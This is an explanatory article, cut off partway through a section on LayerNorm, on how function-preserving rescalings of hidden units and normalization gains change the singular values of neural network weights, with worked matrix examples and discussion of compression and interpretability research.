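# Function-preserving rescalings and the singular values of neural network weights

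## What singular values measure and why they are read as importance

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices and applying simple nonlinear functions in between. The entries of those matrices are the network's weights, and training sets them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces and attaches a non-negative number, called a singular value, to each. Many people who compress trained networks, or try to explain what they compute, take a large singular value as a sign that its piece is important to the computation.

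One problem with reading singular values as importance is that many different settings of the weights can give exactly the same output for every input. In many networks, one can double the weights going into some part and halve the weights coming out of it without changing the output, but the singular values of both matrices change. This is called a function-preserving rescaling, or a "gauge transformation", a term borrowed from physics. To judge how serious the problem is, one first needs to know what a singular value measures.

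### The decomposition

For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the SVD is

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, which together form the spectrum of W. A mode is a singular value σᵢ together with its input direction vᵢ and output direction uᵢ.

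When W multiplies an input x, each mode takes the component of x along v (the dot product vᵀx), multiplies it by σ, and scales u by the result. The output Wx is the sum of these scaled vectors.

Take W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), and it sends (1, −1) to itself. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Because this W is symmetric with positive stretching factors, each mode reads and writes along the same direction; in most weight matrices the two differ. As a sum of modes,

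[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

For the input (1, 0), the mode with σ = 3 contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the mode with σ = 1 contributes (0.5, −0.5). They add up to (2, 1), which is the output of W. Geometrically, W turns the unit circle into an ellipse with half-axes of length 3 and 1, and σ₁ = 3 is the largest factor by which W stretches any input.

The directions are less firmly fixed than the values. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, and if two modes share a singular value, so does applying the same rotation to their u's and to their v's. So when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights mixes the directions of their modes.

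Researchers often summarize a spectrum with one number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, or equivalently of the sum of squared singular values, and is √10 for the example. Stable rank is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, here (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.11. A value near 1 means that one mode dominates, and a matrix with k equal non-zero singular values has a stable rank of k. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the established spectral measures and also uses the tail exponent α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values.

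### Where the matrices sit in a network

In the simplest kind of network, a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function to each resulting number separately. Without the activation function, two successive weight matrices could be replaced by their product, a single matrix. The most common textbook choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number passed from one layer to the next is the output of a hidden unit.

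Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions using several heads in parallel. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. MLP layers process each position separately, applying an input matrix, an activation function, and then an output matrix.

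The query, key, and value matrices and the MLP's first matrix are reading matrices, which take their input from the residual stream. The attention output matrix and the MLP's last matrix are writing matrices, whose outputs the network adds to the stream. At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

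Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step usually brings the vector to a standard size. For a vector x with d entries, the two common versions are

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + βᵢ

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

μ and s² are the mean and variance of the d entries of x, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each channel (entry of the vector) has its own multiplier, the gain γᵢ, and its own shift βᵢ, both learned in training. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which omits LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean.

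### From the closest matrix to the important mode

The mathematical case for ranking modes by singular value is the Eckart–Young theorem (or Eckart–Young–Mirsky). Keeping only the k modes of W with the largest singular values gives a matrix as close to W in Frobenius norm as any matrix of rank at most k, meaning one built from at most k modes. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, give the theorem as the starting point of SVD-based compression. In the example, the closest rank-one matrix to W is the top mode alone, [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]]. Its distance from W is 1, the singular value of the dropped mode.

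The theorem concerns how close one matrix is to another, whereas a mode's importance is how much removing it changes the network's loss (the error that training minimizes) or its behaviour. Inferring importance from closeness requires assumptions about the matrix's inputs and about what happens to its output.

Reading singular values as importance assumes that inputs fill all directions equally. Removing a mode changes the output by σ(vᵀx)u, so the damage depends on both σ and how much of x lies along v. Suppose the inputs to W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] have a typical size of 0.1 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), and vary independently along the two. The mode with σ = 3 then typically contributes 0.3 to the output, and the mode with σ = 1 contributes 1, so removing the mode with the smaller singular value typically changes the output more.

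Engineers who compress language models ran into this problem early. Plain SVD compression ignores the statistics of a layer's inputs, and according to *SAES-SVD* (2026) it often makes a language model much less accurate. The usual fix, called whitening, is to run sample text through the network, collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, find a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, and decompose WS instead of W. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives a short derivation of why this works. The error in the layer's output is (W − W′)X = (WS − W′S)S⁻¹X. The rows of S⁻¹X are perpendicular unit vectors, so multiplying by it preserves the Frobenius norm, and the output error equals the Frobenius distance between WS and W′S. Eckart–Young therefore applies to the output error. In the example, the singular values of WS are in the ratio 0.3 to 1, which reverses the order of the modes.

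Even a whitened ranking depends on the text used to compute it. Zhu and colleagues found that in the language model LLaMA-7B, the top components stayed important on both encyclopedia text and mathematics questions, while the importance of the lower ones depended heavily on the dataset.

The assumption fails worse in some unwhitened matrices than in others, and some measurements can make the failure look worse than it is. In the company preprint *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how much of a layer's output energy (its squared length) falls along each mode's output direction when Google's Gemma-2-2B processes real text. For the MLP's writing matrix, the top modes of the whole matrix averaged only 1.2 to 1.6 percent above a random direction at the five depths they tabulate. Modes from an SVD of separate blocks of columns averaged far more at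 four of the five. Part of this gap is an artefact of the averaging. Output directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares cannot sum to more than the whole. At the preprint's default settings, the comparison would involve 36 modes, whose average share could not exceed 2.8 percent, and an average of 1.2 to 1.6 percent would put roughly half of all the output energy in those 36 modes. Block-wise modes can overlap and count the same energy several times. On this evidence, the top modes of Gemma's writing matrices are used fairly heavily.

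Reading singular values as importance also assumes that later layers respond equally to every output direction. When they don't, even a strongly active mode can be unimportant. Suppose the layer after W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] takes the difference of W's two outputs. The mode with σ = 3 always contributes equally to both outputs, so its contributions cancel. The final result therefore depends only on the mode with σ = 1, and removing the σ = 3 mode doesn't change it for any input.

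Real networks show a milder version of this problem at the unembedding, where no later layer can compensate for a change. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final hidden state of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. The logits changed less than they did under random changes of the same length, yet the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. Singular values weight every token in the vocabulary equally, but a prediction depends mainly on the few likely ones. After "She poured the milk into the", a slight shift between "cup" and "glass" matters more than a large shift among thousands of implausible tokens. The mismatch was confined to one end of the spectrum. Over most of the spectrum, the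 change in prediction per unit of logit change stayed within about a factor of two of the random baseline, and Xu concludes that the singular value remains a reasonable guide there.

### How the reading appears in research

Researchers do infer importance from the size of singular values, and some say so explicitly. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, report that singular values are "often interpreted as the importance of different representational modes". They are describing a common view more than their own, since their fine-tuning experiments led them to give more weight to the singular directions. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, write that singular values "implicitly give an importance score for a group of parameters", and then test the idea on BERT, an older language model. Deleting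 the smallest tenth of the singular values in every layer hurt performance about as much as deleting the second-largest tenth.

Other authors use this reading without testing it. *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, a guide to checking claims about network circuits, describes the SVD of attention matrices as giving "rank-one contributions ordered by importance", but adds that only causal tests can show whether a head is necessary. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) associates larger singular values in the value and output matrices with "stronger write strength to the residual stream". Manvi and Tajreen also call σ a mode's strength. That is a fair description of what σ does inside one matrix, but a claim about importance concerns the whole network and needs evidence from outside that matrix.

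In an influential 2022 study of GPT-2, Beren Millidge and Sid Black also treated a singular value as the importance of its component. They decomposed the MLP matrices and, for each attention head, the product of its output and value matrices. They then multiplied the singular vectors in the residual stream by the unembedding to see which tokens scored highest. These tokens often shared an obvious theme. One head in a late block of GPT-2 medium had a direction with tokens about fire at one end and tokens about ice at the other. Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions in later blocks interpretable, while random matrices produced no themes.

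This is good evidence that singular directions can line up with concepts, but much weaker evidence about what the singular values mean. Multiplying one of those matrices by ten would leave every list of tokens unchanged, because the lists come from unit vectors. When Millidge and Black labelled directions by hand, the one with the largest singular value usually held only very common or very rare tokens, and those in the middle of the range were the easiest to interpret. Automatic labelling with GPT-3 did not reproduce that pattern. Deleting the fire mode did make the word "fire" less likely after a prompt that called for it, but deleting a single mode rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Later work has also concentrated on directions. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports interpretable sub-computations in individual singular directions of transformer weights.

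### One hidden unit

Unequal inputs and selective later layers are problems that better measurement can address, as whitening does for inputs. Rescaling is a problem of another kind, and it already appears in a network with a single hidden unit:

y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6, the network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) maps x = 2 to 6 · ReLU(2) = 12 and x = −2 to 0. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The new network maps 2 to 3 · ReLU(4) = 12 and −2 to 0. The two networks agree on every input because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so halving w₂ cancels the effect of doubling w₁.

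The singular value of a single number, treated as a 1 × 1 matrix, is its absolute value. The rescaling has therefore changed the first layer's singular value from 1 to 2 and the second's from 6 to 3. A factor of a thousand would also have left the function unchanged. The importance of w₁ is the same in both networks, because deleting it from either one makes the output zero for every input. Its effect can't be judged from its size alone.

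## Rescaling hidden units between two layers

The rescaling of a single hidden unit extends to a whole layer, with a separate factor for every unit. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Row j of W₁ holds the weights coming into hidden unit j, and column j of W₂ holds the weights going out of it. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are biases, constants that the network adds after each multiplication. Now choose a positive number for each hidden unit and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere. The product DW₁ multiplies each unit's incoming weights by its number, and W₂D⁻¹ divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The rescaling is

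W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹,

with b₂ left alone. Putting the new weights into the formula gives

W₂D⁻¹ · ReLU(DW₁x + Db₁) + b₂
= W₂D⁻¹ · D · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂
= W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which is the original function. As with a single unit, this works because ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for every a > 0, a property known as positive homogeneity. It fails for negative a: ReLU(−2) is 0, while −ReLU(2) is −2.

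For example, let W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], W₂ = (1, −1) and both biases be zero. The input (1, 0) gives the hidden units the values 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Rescaling with the diagonal matrix D = diag(10, 1) gives the new weights DW₁ = [[20, 10], [1, 2]] and W₂D⁻¹ = (0.1, −1). The hidden values become 20 and 1, and the output is still 0.1 · 20 − 1 = 1.

On a computer, the two outputs agree up to rounding. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden units and applied 200 random rescalings to it. The average change in output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is the size of rounding error in double precision. Rescaling by a power of two does not round the weights, because a computer stores each number as a fraction times a power of two and only the power changes. *Function-Preserving Audits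 of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) uses powers of two from 1/16 to 16 for this reason.

A layer with 4,000 hidden units thus has 4,000 independent factors, and any sequence of rescalings is equivalent to a single rescaling, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own D. A matrix W between two hidden layers becomes D₂WD₁⁻¹, where D₁ belongs to the layer before it and D₂ to the layer after it. The columns of the first matrix cannot be rescaled, because the inputs come from outside the network. The rows of the last matrix cannot be rescaled either, because no later layer could compensate, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes.

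### From training speed to flat minima

Researchers knew about other symmetries of neural networks long before this one. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trace the subject back to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work on permutations, which renumber the hidden units of a layer without changing the function. Permutations don't change the singular values of a weight matrix, because they only reorder its rows or columns.

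*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) considers how rescaling affects training. When a rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by c, it divides the gradient with respect to those weights by c. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the larger the rescaled weights, the smaller their updates. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after one training step.

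Neyshabur and colleagues tested how much this matters on four sets of small images, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. They made a rescaled version of ordinary random starting weights by picking a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, each time multiplying its incoming weights by a random factor, typically around 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Standard training did far worse from the rescaled version, often with errors too large to fit on the plots. Their method, designed to be unaffected by rescaling, gave identical curves from both versions. A follow-up, *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015), calls the operation "node-wise rescaling".

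*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to show that rescaling can change several measures of flatness as much as one likes. The result challenged the belief, held by many researchers, that a trained network performs well on new data when it sits at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

In the one-unit network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 6, so the loss for positive weights is (w₁w₂ − 6)². The two equivalent settings from the earlier example, (1, 6) and (2, 3), both have zero loss. The curvature of the loss along w₁ is 2w₂², which is 72 at (1, 6) and 18 at (2, 3). By this measure, the first minimum is four times as sharp as the second, although both networks compute the same function. A larger rescaling factor would increase the difference without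 changing performance on new data.

This argument proves that the function alone does not determine the curvature, but flatness and performance could still go together among the networks that training produces. Dinh and colleagues therefore concluded that one cannot apply the link between flatness and performance "as is", without further context. Similarly, rescaling means that one cannot infer a singular value's importance directly from its size, but training could still produce scales at which size is a rough guide to importance.

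Later papers raise the same objection to other measures computed from weights. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, examine a method that uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. They prove that it can assign different uncertainties to two networks with identical predictions. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that such networks can also have different gradients, which engineers use to decide which parts of a network to delete.

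Kim also points out that engineers commonly rescale weights in practice. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, and some quantization tools first even out the ranges of weights in adjacent layers without changing the network's function. Someone who downloads a model after this step will compute different singular values from someone who uses the original.

### One factor per layer or one per unit

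Dinh and colleagues needed only one factor per layer. D is then a number c times the identity matrix, which multiplies every singular value of W₁ by c and divides every singular value of W₂ by c. Within each matrix, the ratios between singular values stay the same, as do the order of the modes and their input and output directions. But per-layer rescaling undermines comparisons between matrices, such as the claim that one layer matters more because its singular values are larger. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the ratio of the norms of two matrices joined by a ReLU as pure gauge freedom, while the product of the norms affects the network.

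Per-unit rescaling can. For W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the possibilities look like this:

| Rescaling | New matrix | Singular values | Ratio | Top input direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 3 and 1 | 3 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Per-layer, D = diag(10, 10) | [[20, 10], [10, 20]] | 30 and 10 | 3 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Per-unit, D = diag(10, 1) | [[20, 10], [1, 2]] | 22.4 and 1.34 | 16.8 | (0.89, 0.45) |
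| Per-unit, D = diag(1, 10) | [[2, 1], [10, 20]] | 22.4 and 1.34 | 16.8 | (0.45, 0.89) |

The sum of the squared entries and the determinant are enough to check the singular values for D = diag(10, 1). The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 400 + 100 + 1 + 4 = 505. The product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, 20 · 2 − 10 · 1 = 30. The squares are therefore the two solutions of t² − 505t + 900 = 0, about 503.2 and 1.79, so the singular values are about 22.4 and 1.34.

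The new top input direction comes from the first hidden unit's incoming weights, (2, 1), which point along (0.89, 0.45). Multiplying them by ten makes that row dominate the matrix, so the top mode almost coincides with the unit. Its singular value, 22.4, is almost exactly ten times the length of (2, 1). Multiplying the second unit's weights by ten instead makes the top input direction point almost along (1, 2). In general, rescaling can bring the top input direction arbitrarily close to the direction of any hidden unit's incoming weights, as long as those weights are not all zero.

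Because the directions change, the modes of DW₁ are also not rescaled versions of the modes of W₁. Multiplying each mode of W₁ by D gives [[15, 15], [1.5, 1.5]] and [[5, −5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which add up to DW₁. But their output directions are proportional to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are far from perpendicular, so they are not the modes given by an SVD of DW₁.

This matters when compressing a network by keeping its largest modes, because two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after compression. Keeping only the top mode of W₁ replaces both rows by (1.5, 1.5). Keeping only the top mode of DW₁, then undoing the rescaling for comparison, gives rows of about (2.00, 1.01) and (1.60, 0.81). This preserves the first unit almost perfectly but distorts the second, whose weights should be (1, 2). With W₂ = (1, −1), the input (0, 1) gives −1 in both full networks,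 0 after compressing W₁, and about 0.2 after compressing DW₁.

Whitening does not remove the ambiguity in W₁. Rescaling the hidden units does not change the layer's inputs, and therefore does not change S, so the whitened matrix W₁S becomes DW₁S.

A simple diagonal example shows that rescaling can reverse the order of a weight matrix's singular modes. Let W₁ = diag(3, 1) and let W₂ be the identity matrix, so that the network outputs 3 · ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The top mode of W₁ responds to x₁ and has a singular value of 3, while the other responds to x₂ and has a singular value of 1. Rescaling the hidden units by D = diag(1/3, 3) changes W₁ to diag(1, 3) and W₂ to diag(3, 1/3). The network now computes 3 · ReLU(x₁) and (1/3) · ReLU(3x₂), which equal the original outputs, but the top mode of W₁ now responds to x₂.

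In this example, each mode belongs to one hidden unit, so rescaling preserves its directions and we can match it between the two networks. Removing the mode that takes x₁ as input sets the first output to zero in both networks and leaves the second unchanged. The mode is therefore equally important in both, although its singular value is the largest in one and the smallest in the other.

Rescaling changes the hidden layer's activations as well as the weights. It turns the vector of hidden activations h into Dh, so a unit with large activations is not necessarily important either. A common way to rank hidden units is by the variance of their activations across inputs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling each unit by its own factor can produce any ranking, as long as every unit's variance is nonzero.

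*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ambiguity in comparisons of whole hidden layers. A standard method records how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can have almost unrelated patterns of these similarities. Scaling accounts for only part of this, since Theiss and colleagues also add and duplicate hidden units.

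### How far a spectrum can move

There are limits to what per-unit rescaling can do to a spectrum. Write min(D) and max(D) for the smallest and largest factors in D. For every i,

min(D) · σᵢ(W) ≤ σᵢ(DW) ≤ max(D) · σᵢ(W).

The proof starts from how D acts on a single vector. It multiplies each entry of Wx by a factor between min(D) and max(D), so for every input x,

min(D) · ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖DWx‖ ≤ max(D) · ‖Wx‖,

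where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The Courant–Fischer theorem, a standard result of linear algebra, describes the i-th singular value in terms of such lengths. Take any i-dimensional subspace of inputs and find the unit vector in it that W stretches least. The largest value that this least stretch can reach, over all i-dimensional subspaces, is σᵢ(W). For i = 1 the subspace is a line, and σ₁ is the largest stretch of all. Since D changes every stretch by a factor between min(D) and max(D), it changes the least stretch in each subspace, and the best value over all subspaces, by a factor in the same range.

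For D = diag(10, 1) in the 2 × 2 example, the bound puts the first singular value between 3 and 30 and the second between 1 and 10. The actual values, 22.4 and 1.34, lie inside those ranges. A matrix W between two hidden layers becomes D₂WD₁⁻¹. Applying the bound to each side in turn shows that each singular value is multiplied by a factor between min(D₂)/max(D₁) and max(D₂)/min(D₁).

Because every factor in D is positive, σᵢ(DW) is zero exactly when σᵢ(W) is zero. Rescaling therefore preserves the rank of W, which is its number of non-zero singular values, although it can make a non-zero singular value tiny.

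The bound also limits how much a mild rescaling can explain, because the ratio between two singular values can change by at most a factor of max(D)/min(D). For instance, if all the factors in D lie between 0.5 and 2, a singular value that was 100 times another remains at least 25 times as large. To make the two equal, the largest factor would have to be at least 100 times the smallest.

With no limit on the factors, the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values can usually grow without bound, but there may be a floor below which it can't fall. For W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] the floor is 3, the ratio that the matrix already has. Only the ratio of the two factors matters here, so let D = diag(d, 1). The squared entries of DW₁ add up to 5d² + 5 and its determinant is 3d. If r is the ratio of the singular values, then

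r + 1/r = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(σ₁σ₂) = (5/3)(d + 1/d).

The right-hand side is smallest at d = 1, where it equals 10/3 and r is 3. It grows without limit as d becomes very large or very small, so rescaling can produce any ratio of 3 or more, but none smaller.

The floor exists because D changes the lengths of the rows but not the angles between them. A square matrix with equal singular values must have perpendicular rows of equal length. The rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) are not perpendicular, and no positive scaling can make them so.

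Extra hidden units can remove the floor. Suppose a third unit has incoming weights (1, −1), making the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2], [1, −1]], with singular values 3 and about 1.73. Doubling the third unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the matrix to [[2, 1], [1, 2], [2, −2]]. Its two columns are perpendicular and both have length 3, so both singular values are 3. Someone who reads singular values as importance would see a dominant mode in the first network and none in the second, though both compute the same function.

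For a matrix with at least as many hidden units as inputs, the general condition comes from writing out (DW)ᵀ(DW), whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of DW. If wⱼ is the vector of weights coming into unit j, and dⱼ is its factor, then

(DW)ᵀ(DW) = d₁²w₁w₁ᵀ + d₂²w₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each term wⱼwⱼᵀ is an outer product, a square matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of wⱼ. The spectrum is flat when the sum of these terms is a multiple of the identity matrix, so rescaling can achieve a flat spectrum only if some choice of positive weights makes the weighted sum of the outer products of the units' incoming vectors a multiple of the identity. In frame theory, a set of vectors that allows this is called a scalable frame, though the usual definition also lets some weights be zero.

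Most large matrices fail this test. With n inputs, all n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal must be zero and the n diagonal entries must be equal, for a total of (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 conditions. With m hidden units, there are only m − 1 ratios of factors to choose. For 1,000 inputs and 4,000 hidden units, that means about 500,000 conditions and 3,999 free choices, so almost no matrix of that shape can be rescaled to have an exactly flat spectrum. This count does not determine how close to flat the spectrum can come.

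A matrix in the middle of a network can be rescaled in more ways, because the previous layer's factors rescale its columns. The matrix [[1, 2], [1, −2]] has singular values of about 2.83 and 1.41. Rescaling its rows alone cannot bring their ratio below 2, by the same calculation as before. Halving its second column gives [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which has two equal singular values. The previous layer can offset this change by doubling the incoming weights and bias of its second unit. Column scaling does not always lower the ratio. For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the ratio stays at 3 or more even with both kinds of scaling.

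Rescaling can thus change singular values less freely than it can change measures that score each unit separately. Kim proves that rescaling can rank the parts of a network in any order by gradient size, provided that each part has its own free factor and non-zero gradients on both sides of the rescaling. One can then adjust each score without changing the others. A singular value depends on all the rows at once, and the angles between the rows restrict which combinations of singular values can occur.

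### Which activation functions allow it

A positively homogeneous function, meaning one with f(az) = a · f(z) for every a > 0, equals f(1) · z for positive z and f(−1) · |z| for negative z, so its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. Theiss and colleagues write every such function except a single straight line as δ|z| + mz, with δ not equal to zero. ReLU has δ = m = 1/2. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, also has this form, so the rescaling is exact for it too.

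Some activation functions need a different factor on the outgoing weights. With f(z) = z², multiplying the incoming weights by a multiplies the unit's output by a², so the outgoing weights must be divided by a². The same is true of squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out in general which linear changes before an activation function can be undone by a linear change after it.

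| Activation function | Allowed factor a on incoming weights | Factor on outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Any a > 0 | 1/a |
| Squared ReLU | Any a > 0 | 1/a² |
| None (a linear unit) | Any a other than 0 | 1/a |
| tanh | 1 or −1 | 1/a |
| Sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | Only 1 | 1 |

The sign flip that tanh permits negates a row or column of a weight matrix, which does not change the matrix's singular values. A network that uses only tanh or sigmoid units therefore has no hidden-unit rescaling that changes its singular values.

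Godfrey and colleagues prove that even with ReLU, the next layer's weights can exactly undo an invertible linear change to a layer's inputs only if the change permutes the units, scales them by positive factors, or does both. They trained a small image classifier, then applied either a random permutation with scaling or a random rotation to the inputs of one ReLU layer. They froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost significantly less accuracy after the permutation and scaling than after the rotation, which the next layer's weights can't undo.

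GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions common in language models, fail the test because their graphs bend gradually. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU(1) is about 0.73, but half of SiLU(2) is about 0.88, so doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones changes the output.

Rescaling can still be a good approximation for some units. *nGPT* (2024) notes that SiLU is close to ReLU for inputs of large magnitude and close to z/2 for inputs z near zero. Within either range, doubling the input and halving the output changes the result very little. For example, SiLU(0.01) is 0.00503, and half of SiLU(0.02) is 0.00505. The approximation is poor when the factor moves a unit's input from one range to the other. With a factor of 1,000, the input 0.01 becomes 10, and SiLU(10)/1,000 is about 0.01, twice the correct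 value.

GPT-2 uses GELU in its MLP layers, so rescaling their hidden units does not exactly preserve the network's function. The rescaling objection therefore applies at most approximately to the MLP spectra that Millidge and Black studied, and anyone raising it would have to show how large a rescaling GPT-2 tolerates before its behaviour changes.

Many newer language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, have gated MLP layers, and there an exact rescaling returns. The usual design, SwiGLU, computes

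MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit multiplies a gate, which passes through SiLU, by a second number from the "up" matrix, which passes through no activation function at all. Because the unit's output is linear in that second number, replacing W_up by DW_up and W_down by W_downD⁻¹ leaves the layer's output unchanged. Kim lists this rescaling among the exact symmetries of Llama-style models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds that the factors may also be negative, though only their size affects the spectrum.

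Suppose a unit's gate receives 1 and outputs 0.731, its up value is 3 and its outgoing weight is 2. The unit contributes 2 · 0.731 · 3, or about 4.39. Doubling the up value and halving the outgoing weight gives 1 · 0.731 · 6, the same number. Halving the outgoing weight but doubling the gate's input instead of the up value gives 1 · 1.762 · 3, or about 5.29. Per-unit rescaling can therefore change the spectra of W_up and W_down in these models, within the bound above, but not the spectrum of W_gate.

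## Folding normalization gains into the weights

In the Llama and Qwen models, an RMSNorm multiplies each channel by its own gain just before the weight matrices that take the normalized vector as input. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of each of these matrices leaves the output unchanged. Unlike rescaling the hidden units of a gated MLP, this can change the singular values of W_gate.

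Let z be the normalized vector before the gain acts on it. The layer then computes

W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b = (W · diag(γ))z + (Wβ + b),

where W · diag(γ) is W with column j multiplied by γⱼ. For RMSNorm, β is zero. The network applies W · diag(γ) to z, but the file of trained weights holds W and γ separately, and someone who loads W and computes its SVD decomposes only part of what the layer does. Folding replaces W by W · diag(γ) and b by Wβ + b, then sets every gain to one and every shift to zero.

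The split between gain and weight in the file is arbitrary. For any vector s of positive numbers, the change

γ → γ/s, β → β/s, W → W · diag(s),

with the divisions taken entry by entry, preserves the function. The folded matrix is the same for every s, because diag(s) and diag(1/s) cancel.

For example, if W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and γ = (0.5, 2), folding gives [[1, 2], [0.5, 4]]. The squared entries of this matrix sum to 21.25 and its determinant is 3, so its squared singular values solve t² − 21.25t + 9 = 0. The solutions are about 20.82 and 0.43, so the singular values are about 4.56 and 0.66. The table shows three equivalent ways to store this layer.

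| Stored gain | Stored matrix | Singular values | Top input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 3 and 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 1), folded | [[1, 2], [0.5, 4]] | 4.56 and 0.66 | (0.20, 0.98) |
| (0.125, 8) | [[8, 0.25], [4, 0.5]] | 8.96 and 0.33 | (1.00, 0.05) |

From the stored matrix alone, one would conclude that the top mode reads both channels equally, almost only the second, or almost only the first.

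Matrices that share a gain must be rescaled together. In a Llama model, one gain serves the query, key and value matrices, and another serves W_gate and W_up (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*). Multiplying a column of the query matrix by ten therefore means multiplying the same column of the key and value matrices by ten, so choosing s to suit one of the three also affects the spectra of the other two.

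Whitening also makes the result independent of the split. The singular values of the whitened matrix WS equal those of WX, which holds the layer's outputs on the sample text before the bias, and those outputs are the same for every s. An SVD of the weights alone depends on the split unless the gains are folded in first.

### The extra freedom in LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies the gain, so the entries of z add up to zero. Adding the same number to every entry of a row of the folded matrix therefore does not change the output, because that number multiplies the sum of the entries of z, which is zero.

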